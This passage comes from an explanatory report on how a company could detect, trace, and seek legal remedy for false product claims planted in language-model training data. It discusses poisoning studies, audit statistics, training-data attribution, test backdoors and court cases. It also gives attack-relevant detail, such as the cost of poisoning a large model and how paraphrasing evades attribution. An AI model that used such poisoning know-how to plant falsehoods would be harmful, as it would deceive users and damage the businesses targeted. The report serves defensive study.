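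Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the misinformation had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. So the effect was only just distinguishable from noise, even though the researchers had unpoisoned models to compare with.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the controls on five medical benchmarks. Instruction tuning and changes to the prompt didn't undo the effect of the poisoning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, concludes that benchmark scores alone can't serve as the main safety signal.

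This result is more relevant to Arden than the 250-document backdoor in one respect, because the false articles had to compete with accurate ones from PubMed, a large archive of medical research included in the Pile. But the researchers counted harmful content in general, whereas Arden needs the model to repeat one particular claim. They estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That estimate keeps the poison rate at 0.001% of a larger training set, so it assumes that the attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned articles.

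The team, based at NYU Langone, also built a screen that checks the medical statements in a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. NYU Langone reports that the screen caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. That figure doesn't measure how often the screen flags harmless answers. The screen also can't distinguish a planted falsehood from an ordinary error.

Brill could build a tiny version from a few dozen facts about the B40 in its repair records. It would catch a chatbot that said three in ten B40s break down, but not one that left the B40 off a shortlist.

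### Designing a brand audit

To find a subtler effect, Brill would need a brand audit, which involves asking a chatbot many questions about competing products and counting how often it favours each one.

Each comparison should appear in two versions, one with Brill's printer first and one with Arden's first. Base models favour whichever brand comes first, so Parikh showed models every list in both orders.

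Brill can also swap the name on a product description. Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five real product pages while changing the brand name on one of them. They chose a page that usually ranked near third, so it could move either way. If the same specification sheet ranks lower with Brill's name on it than with Arden's, the name must be responsible. That still wouldn't prove poisoning, because the pages Monaco and colleagues tested also dropped in rank under invented names, and the models that Chu and Hou tested always preferred a real brand to otherwise identical invented ones.

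An audit also has to vary the wording of its questions. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 product categories. When asked to name a brand, a model gave its usual answer 89% of the time. When asked to recommend brands and then pick one, it chose that brand only 31% of the time. An audit that asked only for the name of a printer maker would mostly measure how well known each brand is. Monaco and colleagues also put short descriptions of different buyers before their questions, because a thrifty customer and an experienced one may get different advice.

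Brill should switch search off to distinguish what a chatbot learned in training from what it retrieves. Brill can't assume that a chatbot will search whenever search is on. In Monaco and colleagues' tests, Gemini searched in only 44% of the calls that allowed it to. In Parikh's spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web but answered all 42 questions from memory.

Direct answers are a poor guide to a model's decisions, so the audit also needs open-ended tasks, such as drawing up a shortlist or estimating the yearly cost of ten printers. These are harder to score. Monaco and colleagues used a second model to list the brands in each answer, and in a manual check of 30 answers, 96% of the extracted names were correct. Tian and Rizoiu had people label the bushfire answers without knowing which text each model had been trained on, a precaution Brill could copy.

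### How many questions it takes

Suppose for now that Brill has a matched control, and that the control favours the B40 in half of all comparisons. A common standard for such a test is 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that the test wrongly reports a difference between two identical models 5% of the time. The second means that it detects a real shift of the expected size 80% of the time. The usual formula is then

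comparisons per model = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ shift² ≈ 3.92 ÷ shift²

The 2 accounts for the noise in both models' results, 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single either-or result, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the planted comments shifted the base model's preference by 11.2 points at the lowest poison rate. After post-training, 2.3 points of that shift remained.

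11.2 points: 3.92 ÷ 0.112² ≈ 310 comparisons per model

2.3 points: 3.92 ÷ 0.023² ≈ 7,400 comparisons per model

Brill's customers use the post-trained model, so the larger number is the relevant one.

Both numbers hold only if every comparison is independent, and ten paraphrases of one question provide much less evidence than ten different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions could roughly triple the standard error, a measure of a score's uncertainty. Brill would then need about nine times as many comparisons, or roughly 67,000 for the smaller shift.

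Asking each question repeatedly helps only up to a point. In Miller's example, every question has two possible answers, and some questions nearly always get the same one while others are close to a coin toss. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two-thirds. By that calculation, Brill would still need about 2,500 different questions to detect a shift of 2.3 points. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, also suggests that a few repeats are enough. In a study of 250 questions, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

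Collecting answers is easier than writing enough different questions. Monaco and colleagues collected thousands of answers using only 80 basic questions, and they calculated their margins of error from the number of questions rather than answers. Writing 2,500 really different questions about one office printer might be impossible.

Brill can reduce the number of questions needed by asking both models the same ones and comparing their scores question by question. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number. Reading the probability of each answer, where the system provides it, removes the noise from sampling individual answers. Miller warns against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, just to get steadier answers. Lowering it changes the behaviour Brill wants to measure and can increase the variation between questions.

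Brill should also run the audit twice on the same unchanged chatbot. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. *evalci* (2026) notes that a model can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models. If Brill's audit finds a shift between the two runs, a shift of that size between two versions of the chatbot is little evidence of a real change.

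If Brill knows what Arden wrote, it should look for that claim first, because this takes far fewer answers than measuring a slight preference. Suppose a clean model mentions early failures in 1% of its answers about the B40, and a poisoned one in 3.3%. The shift is again 2.3 points, but about 620 independent answers per model would be enough, because the clean model's answers vary so little on this point. With a larger effect, such as the false arson claim in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, a few dozen answers can be enough.

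### No clean model to compare with

Brill doesn't have a matched control. The developer could make one by retraining the model without the suspect pages, but this would be very expensive for a large commercial model. An outsider has to use a substitute, and any substitute may differ from the chatbot by more than the effect of the planted text.

An even split between two brands is the simplest substitute, but after post-training, Graf and colleagues' clean models favoured the brands in question between 51.3% and 56.5% of the time, depending on the model's size. That spread of about five points is more than twice the shift Brill is looking for.

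An older version of the chatbot is more similar, but its post-training may differ. In Parikh's study, preference training alone moved brand choices by 11 to 24 points, so a routine update could easily hide a shift of two or three points or be mistaken for one.

Comparing different companies' models works no better. Arden's text may have reached all the companies, so agreement between their chatbots doesn't show that any chatbot is free of it. Models also differ for innocent reasons. Parikh reports that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, while other companies' models named it in 15%. Anthropic could mistake that gap for evidence that somebody had poisoned the other models against Claude.

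Even two clean models disagree. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful control that differed from the first only in its random starting point, and it made some different decisions. They therefore measured the effect of false text as

changes from a clean to a poisoned model − average changes between two clean models

Brill can imitate this by also tracking a similar printer, but that doubles the number of comparisons needed because the other printer's change is noisy too. Even if only the B40's results get worse, the cause could be a product recall or a run of honest bad reviews.

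### Tracing an answer to its training text

An investigator who has the training data can use training-data attribution to try to trace an answer back to the documents that led to it.

One kind of attribution estimates influence, meaning how much the answer would have changed if a particular document had been missing from training. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model without each document in turn, and nobody can train a large model billions of times. Influence methods instead use gradients, which describe how to adjust each of the model's parameters to make a piece of text more likely.

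1. The investigator takes the suspicious answer, such as a warning about the B40, and computes its gradient.
2. The investigator computes a gradient for each training document, which approximates how that document pushed the model during training.
3. A program compares each document's gradient with the answer's. If they point the same way, training on the document probably made the answer more likely.
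4. The program ranks the documents by score.

The score is roughly g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document), where g is a gradient and H⁻¹ corrects for how the parameters affect one another.

*TRAK* (2023) presents a method for attribution at scale and describes a test that resembles Brill's problem. Researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts and pick out facts that it gets right only afterwards. The attribution method then has to find the abstracts that express each fact. The test is imperfect because an abstract can express a fact without being the source the model learned it from.

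The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because step 2 requires a calculation for every document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes influence functions as intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens. An investigator could reduce the work by first selecting the documents that mention the B40.

Liu and colleagues' own tool, OLMoTrace, searches for matching text instead. It works with several of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The developers built an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so that the tool can find any phrase quickly. The tool processes each answer in five steps.

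1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For an answer of average length in their test, 458 tokens, that means 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and extracts that come from the same document.
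5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and the answer.

For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on one rented server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no AI chips. Renting that server would be a trivial expense for a big AI company. If such a model repeated Arden's claim in Arden's words, Brill could probably find the page and its web address within seconds.

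Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that a document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same words from another page, or combined common phrases on its own.

Failing to find a match doesn't rule out Arden's page as the source either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after changing the names in it. The tool did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets of more than 15, it fell 30 to 45 points behind on a measure of how near the top it ranked the true source, because every changed name interrupted the match. Paraphrasing Arden's claim would also interrupt a match, and so would a developer rewriting web pages before training on them.

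If the training data were open, Brill could search it for "B40" and read the results to see whether Arden's pages got in and how many accurate pages were there too. To find out whether Arden's pages changed the model, somebody would still have to train a copy without them.

Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model, because both kinds of attribution require the training data and influence estimates also require the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. A commercial developer could therefore trace its own model's answer about the B40, but Brill can only ask the developer to do so.

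### Harmless test markers

A developer that looks for planted falsehoods and finds none can't tell whether its model is clean or its methods are poor. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the experiment on HP and Epson, proposed that developers find out by putting harmless backdoors into large pretraining runs at several poison rates, then checking which ones still work after post-training. The researchers credit the idea to earlier work, including Google's report on PaLM 2.

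With these markers, a developer could measure how much planted text it takes to affect a full-size commercial model, which experiments on small models can only suggest. The developer could also test detection methods fairly, because it would know exactly what it had planted.

Backdoor markers wouldn't reveal much about Arden's kind of attack, which has no trigger. A closer test would use fictional printers. The developer could add documents calling some of them unreliable, varying the number from printer to printer, and neutral documents about the others. Staff who didn't know which printers had been disparaged would then audit the finished model. The share of planted claims they found would be the audit's detection rate, and the share of neutral printers they wrongly flagged would be its false-alarm rate.

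Finding a planted claim about an imaginary printer would be easier than finding a real attack, because nothing else in the training data would contradict the claim. The developer could make the test more realistic by adding favourable reviews of the same printer. It would also need to keep the markers secret until the tests were over, because articles explaining them could otherwise reach the next training set and spoil the comparison.

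## Can a victim prove who did it, and can the damage be undone?

Brill would ideally prove five things to hold Arden responsible for what a chatbot says about the B40, but it has good evidence for only one.

| What Brill needs to prove | Best evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The document was false | Repair records and independent tests | Brill and testing laboratories |
| The document was in the training data | The finished training set | The AI developer |
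| The document caused the answer | A copy of the model trained without it | Nobody, unless the developer trains one |
| The publisher knew it was false | Test records, drafts and messages | Arden and any GEO firm it hired |
| Arden was behind it | Contracts, payments and website registrations | Arden, the GEO firm, banks and web hosts |

Uncertainty compounds across the five items in this chain. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

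Brill could start with the training data, because Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it saves. If Arden's page is in the index, developers could have trained on it, but most saved pages are filtered out before training. Showing that the page caused the answer is hard even for the developer, because attribution methods can only identify likely documents. It is much easier if the chatbot found the page by search, since the answer may link to it and the developer may have a record of what the system retrieved.

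Brill should save dated copies of Arden's page and of the chatbot's answers before it complains to anyone, because Arden can rewrite or delete the page in minutes and the developer may withdraw the model.

Regulators can obtain records that Brill can't. *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元* (杨, 2026) describes the investigation of Baifu Technology, the Beijing GEO firm fined for making up its own rating. Officials visited its office in May 2026 and found six award plaques that the firm had paid for itself. They obtained messages and payment records for two of them. They also found that Baifu had adapted its invented figures from other firms' marketing and used media agencies to spread them so that it would rank higher in AI search. Records like these could tie Arden to a planted page. But the officials knew which firm to investigate because Baifu was promoting itself.

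If the page is anonymous, Brill could file a US lawsuit against an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the web host to identify its customer. US courts usually want some evidence for the claim before they order this, because the law protects anonymous speech.

Voluntary standards may also lead GEO firms to keep better records, though a firm willing to smear a client's rival probably wouldn't follow them. Search Engine Journal's *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* describes standards that a Chinese advertising association published in September 2026, which call for audit trails, ban certain tactics and make firms responsible for correcting errors.

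### Innocent explanations and other culprits

A chatbot's false claim often has no planted document behind it. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes a German doctor who had left his post as a chief physician. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode linked him to a serious criminal allegation and described the court proceedings that followed, which were real but involved another former professor. A chatbot could similarly blame the B40 for the recall of another company's printer with a similar name. If Brill can't find the claim on any web page, this kind of error is a more likely explanation, though the original page may have disappeared.

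Whoever wrote a false page may not have lied. A reviewer may have tested printers from one bad batch, or early B40s may have broken down before Brill fixed the fault. In the second case the page was true when its author wrote it, and a model trained on it would be out of date.

AI systems can also present satire as fact. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI data, which was set up in January and has 46,000 followers. One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after being bitten by his 205-year-old vice-president. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary said that Trump had died of rabies, but left out the details that made the joke obvious. The error had apparently gone by the time AdNews reported it ten weeks later, so it probably came from search rather than training. Reddit took no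 action against the group because it considered the posts clearly satirical.

Some activists want to feed future models enough bad material to make them less useful, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. A company could be harmed without being a target if one of their invented stories happens to mention it. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the poisoning groups' methods are functionally similar to those brands use to improve their standing in AI answers. A victim therefore can't identify the culprit from the method alone, but the choice of subjects might help. Activists have no reason to favor Arden's printers, and false pages on subjects as varied as presidents and printers look more like activism than a set of pages that all attack Brill.

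Even a page that attacks Brill and praises Arden may not be Arden's work. A marketer who earns commission on Arden's printers could have written it without telling the company. Brill's other competitors would also gain if Brill lost customers, and one of them could have written the page to cast suspicion on Arden.

In Montway v. Nexus, a current American lawsuit, two companies that arrange car transport accuse a competitor of putting links to their websites on spam sites, under labels such as "online casino" and "illegal drug distribution". They say this made them look connected to the spam and led Google to trust their sites less. A company willing to do that to a rival's search ranking might also plant pages that made the rival look responsible for poisoning training data.

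### Suing over the page in the United States

Brill may not have to prove anything about the model. The Lanham Act, the main federal law on false advertising, lets a company sue over commercial advertising or promotion that misrepresents the qualities of "another person's goods, services, or commercial activities". Brill would have to show that Arden's claim was false or misleading, that it mattered to buyers, and that it had harmed Brill or was likely to. It wouldn't have to show that Arden knew the claim was false.

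Brill could sue over Arden's web page even if no model ever trained on it. A page on Arden's own site that steers readers to Arden's printers would probably count as advertising. A fake independent review might also count, once Brill had shown who paid for it. Brill would need evidence about training data only if it sought compensation for sales lost through chatbots.

It is less clear whether the law covers text that nobody is meant to read. In June 2026, a federal court in Illinois let the false-advertising claim in Montway v. Nexus go ahead. The court compared the alleged links to negative advertising, because both are meant to disparage a competitor. The ruling doesn't establish that Nexus placed the links, since a court assumes at this stage that the accusations are true.

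In *court allows TM and false advertising claims against "toxic backlink" SEO disparagement*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) questions the reasoning of the Illinois ruling. She points out that the alleged harm is purely algorithmic and would exist even if no customer saw the links. She also doesn't see what makes the links comparable to traditional advertising, which is what the law covers in that part of the country. Brill could argue that text written for a language model is advertising if other courts follow the ruling, but Arden might be safer with pages that no human visits if they share Tushnet's doubts.

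Brill can also sue under state law for trade libel, a damaging falsehood about a company's products. It generally has to prove that Arden knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the statement caused a specific financial loss. The loss is harder to prove, because an office manager who drops the B40 after a conversation with a chatbot doesn't tell Brill why. The time limit for suing can be as short as a year in some states and usually runs from publication, so it might expire before a model trained on the page comes out.

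Claimants have also struggled to prove loss in cases that didn't involve planted text. The Illinois court dismissed a claim under California law because the two transport companies hadn't identified any potential customer in California whom the links had affected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Decision in China* (2026) reports a similar case in Nanjing, where Baidu's AI answers included a false claim that a lawyer had been sentenced to three years in prison. In March 2026, an appeal court upheld an order for Baidu to apologise in writing, but the lawyer got no compensation because he hadn't provided enough evidence of his losses.

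### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. Article 15 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that try to manipulate the systems' training data. Providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name.

This is unlikely to help Brill. High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, but not a general chatbot that recommends printers. Article 15 also places no duty on the poisoner. The Act has separate rules requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but a false claim about one printer is hardly a systemic risk.

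Brill would do better to sue Arden under national competition law. In Germany, a company that makes a damaging factual claim about a competitor's products breaks the law unless it can prove the claim true. Arden would therefore have to prove its claim, which would require records of tests that it never ran.

### Small fines and damages in China

China has had more GEO enforcement than anywhere else in these sources, and its existing laws seem to cover most of what Arden did. The Advertising Law forbids advertisements that are false or disparage other companies' products. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law forbids businesses from inventing or spreading false information that damages another business's reputation. A 2025 revision also forbids them from getting someone else to do it, which would fit a company that hires a GEO firm. In udn's *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料*, the lawyer Yi Xu adds that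 using technical means to hide a competitor while pushing one's own product up the recommendations may break the same law.

Arden's fake test results might also attract regulators' attention. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) describes a guide that the national market regulator issued in June 2026 on advertisements that quote data, surveys or other material from third parties. Among other things, the guide limits inventing a tiny product category to be first in it.

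Lawyers disagree about how well existing law fits GEO. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* reports that most authorities and commentators think existing laws apply, though some want a clause on AI data poisoning added to the competition law. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), considers the definition of GEO abuse, the liability for it and the penalties all unsettled. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) proposes judging each kind of GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. An invented failure rate would clearly fail the test of truthfulness, so the liability of the GEO firm and the AI developer is less certain than that of the company that commissioned the claim.

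The penalties have been too small to deter a large company. In the Wuxi case, where a software company published AI-written reviews of a competitor's product, the court awarded 3,000 yuan (about $440), according to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026). That would pay for placing 60 articles at 50 yuan each. The judge said the warning mattered more than the sum. The victim did not have to prove damage to its reputation. Mondaq explains that the court instead applied the competition law's general clause and relied on the traffic and sales opportunities that the articles had taken away.

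The 50,000-yuan fines on two GEO firms are no more than the price Caixin Global gives for one client's quarterly service.

A court in Hangzhou ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan for an AI tool that wrote fake product recommendations for a social media platform. People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* reports that the companies called their tool neutral. The court replied that what matters is where people use a technology, whom it targets and how they apply it. That reasoning would also make it hard for a generative engine optimization (GEO) firm that sells smears to defend itself by calling its technology neutral.

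In the Hangzhou case, the money went to the platform because the fake posts had damaged its collection of authentic reviews. An AI developer might be able to make a similar claim. The lawyer Shen Cheng told 陈 that filling a model's data with false material could count as unfair competition against the company that runs the model. Brill's best hope in court might therefore be for a developer, which already has the training data, to sue Arden on its own behalf.

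### Should the developer be liable too?

German courts disagree about whose statement an AI answer is. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that tied two publishers to scams. Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* explains that none of the cited pages made this connection, and that the court treated the overview as Google's own content. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Google announced an appeal and then settled.

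In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in the doctor's case and threatened fines of up to €250,000 per violation. A Berlin court had taken the opposite view in June, in a case where an AI Overview showed cheap imitations next to a perfume company's brand names. The court treated the overview as a new format for search results rather than as Google's own speech.

None of these cases involved planted text, and it could be harder to hold the developer responsible for a planted falsehood. The AI answers in the Munich and Aachen cases made connections that their sources didn't. An AI Overview that accurately repeated Arden's page would be more like the one in the Berlin case, which correctly reported what other sites said. A claim learned in training is different because the chatbot usually gives no source, so the developer can't easily argue that it was only summarising one.

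American law gives online services more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for content that others provide, though courts have not settled whether a model's answer counts as somebody else's content. The Volokh Conspiracy had counted nine US libel cases over AI answers by July 2026.

The argument for making developers liable is that they choose the data, earn money from the answers and are the only ones who can correct the model. China's interim measures on generative AI already move in this direction by requiring providers to take effective steps to make training data more truthful and accurate (Article 7). When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report it to the authorities (Article 14).

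One argument against holding the developer liable is that Arden deceived it too, and no known filter can pick a well-written lie out of billions of pages. Another, made by Search Engine Journal, is that a company liable for what its AI says about businesses has every incentive to hedge or to leave out the ones it can't verify. Brill would gain little from that, since it also loses sales if a chatbot never mentions the B40. And if developers removed every claim that a manufacturer disputed, buyers would no longer learn from chatbots which printers really do break down.

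The lawyer Zhang Yanlai told China's 21st Century Business Herald that a provider usually shouldn't be liable for unknowingly collecting false material if it acts promptly on a complaint. But Zhang said the provider should share liability for the additional harm if its system had obvious flaws, or if it ignored warning signs such as a sudden flood of pages about one unknown product.

This seems the fairest approach to planted documents. A developer can't be expected to find Arden's page unprompted, but once Brill has identified it, the developer can compare the claim with Brill's repair records. The doctor in Aachen sent Google a detailed explanation in late August, and in mid-September Google said it would take no action. Under Zhang's test, a developer would have a weak defense from that point on. Complaints would still need evidence, because companies will also complain about honest reviews.

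### Getting the falsehood out

Brill probably cares more about what the chatbot tells the next customer than about winning in court. Its options depend on whether the chatbot finds the claim through search or learned it during training.

| Remedy | Who can do it | If the chatbot finds the claim by search | If the model has learned the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or remove the page | Arden or its web host | Works once the search index updates | Helps only future models |
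| Publish accurate material | Brill and independent reviewers | Helps most when little else exists | Helps mainly future models |
| Block the page in search | The search engine | Works in that search engine | No effect |
| Train on the correct facts | The developer | Doesn't remove the page | Repairs direct answers, but not always decisions |
| Edit the learned fact | The developer | Doesn't remove the page | Often incomplete |
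| Retrain without the page | The developer | Doesn't remove the page | Most reliable, and most expensive |

Brill's obvious first step is to ask for the page to be removed, which doesn't require proving anything about a model. In China, the Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright"* campaign announced a two-month drive in 2026 to remove malicious material about companies quickly. But takedowns can also remove honest criticism. One GEO firm told 陈 that, with a client's authorisation, it could get unfavourable posts deleted by filing complaints.

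Brill can also ask search engines to act. Google's spam policy now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated responses in its search results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this wording to May 15, 2026, and notes that the change added no new rules but clarified that existing ones also apply to AI answers. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results.

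The policy targets manipulation rather than falsehood. It lists practices such as mass-producing pages of little value, buying expired web addresses for their ranking, and placing articles on a respected site mainly to benefit from its reputation. A GEO campaign could easily involve all three. A single carefully written false article on Arden's own site doesn't clearly match any of them, although Google reserves the right to act against other kinds of spam. Anyone can report a page, but Google promises only to use the reports to improve its detection systems. The policy applies only to Google Search, so enforcing it wouldn't remove the page from a rival chatbot's search index or from anyone's training data.

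Publishing accurate material is the only remedy Brill largely controls. It works best in search when the subject is a data void, as the Apollo-9 was. Digiday cites an estimate from ZeroClick Labs that product and service guides account for up to 28% of the sources AI search cites, so a detailed B40 manual might help more than a press release. Independent tests would be better still, since Digiday also cites a survey of 1,000 consumers in which only 29% would believe a company over an AI answer that contradicted it. Accurate pages should also help with future models, provided the pages don't keep repeating "three in ten".

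If a model has already learned the claim, its developer has to repair it. Further training on clean text may not make the claim fade, and Tian and Rizoiu found that training on the correct facts can fix a model's direct answers without fixing its decisions. The developer should therefore test a repair by having the model draw up shortlists and complete purchasing tasks, as well as by asking it "Is the B40 reliable?"

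Model editing is a more targeted option. The developer locates the parts of the model that seem to link the B40 with breakdowns, then changes a small number of parameters so that the model gives a different answer. This is quick, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models frequently failed to adjust related facts. After an edit, a chatbot might call the B40 reliable and still include constant repairs in a budget for it.

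An edit also doesn't necessarily erase what was there before. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts from an edited model 38% of the time. That matters more for a leaked password than for a slander, because Brill doesn't mind if a determined expert can extract Arden's claim, as long as ordinary customers never see it. A filter that blocks the claim in finished answers might therefore satisfy a court order like the one in Aachen, but it wouldn't help if an agent rejected the B40 without saying why.

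Retraining from scratch without the planted pages is the only remedy that removes their influence by design. It requires a complete list of those pages, including forum posts and articles that repeated Arden's claim, and it costs more than any developer would spend on one printer. But developers regularly train new models anyway, and leaving a known page out of the next training set costs almost nothing. If Brill identifies the page in time, the falsehood may last only as long as the current model. If nobody tells the developer and the page stays online, the next model could learn it again.
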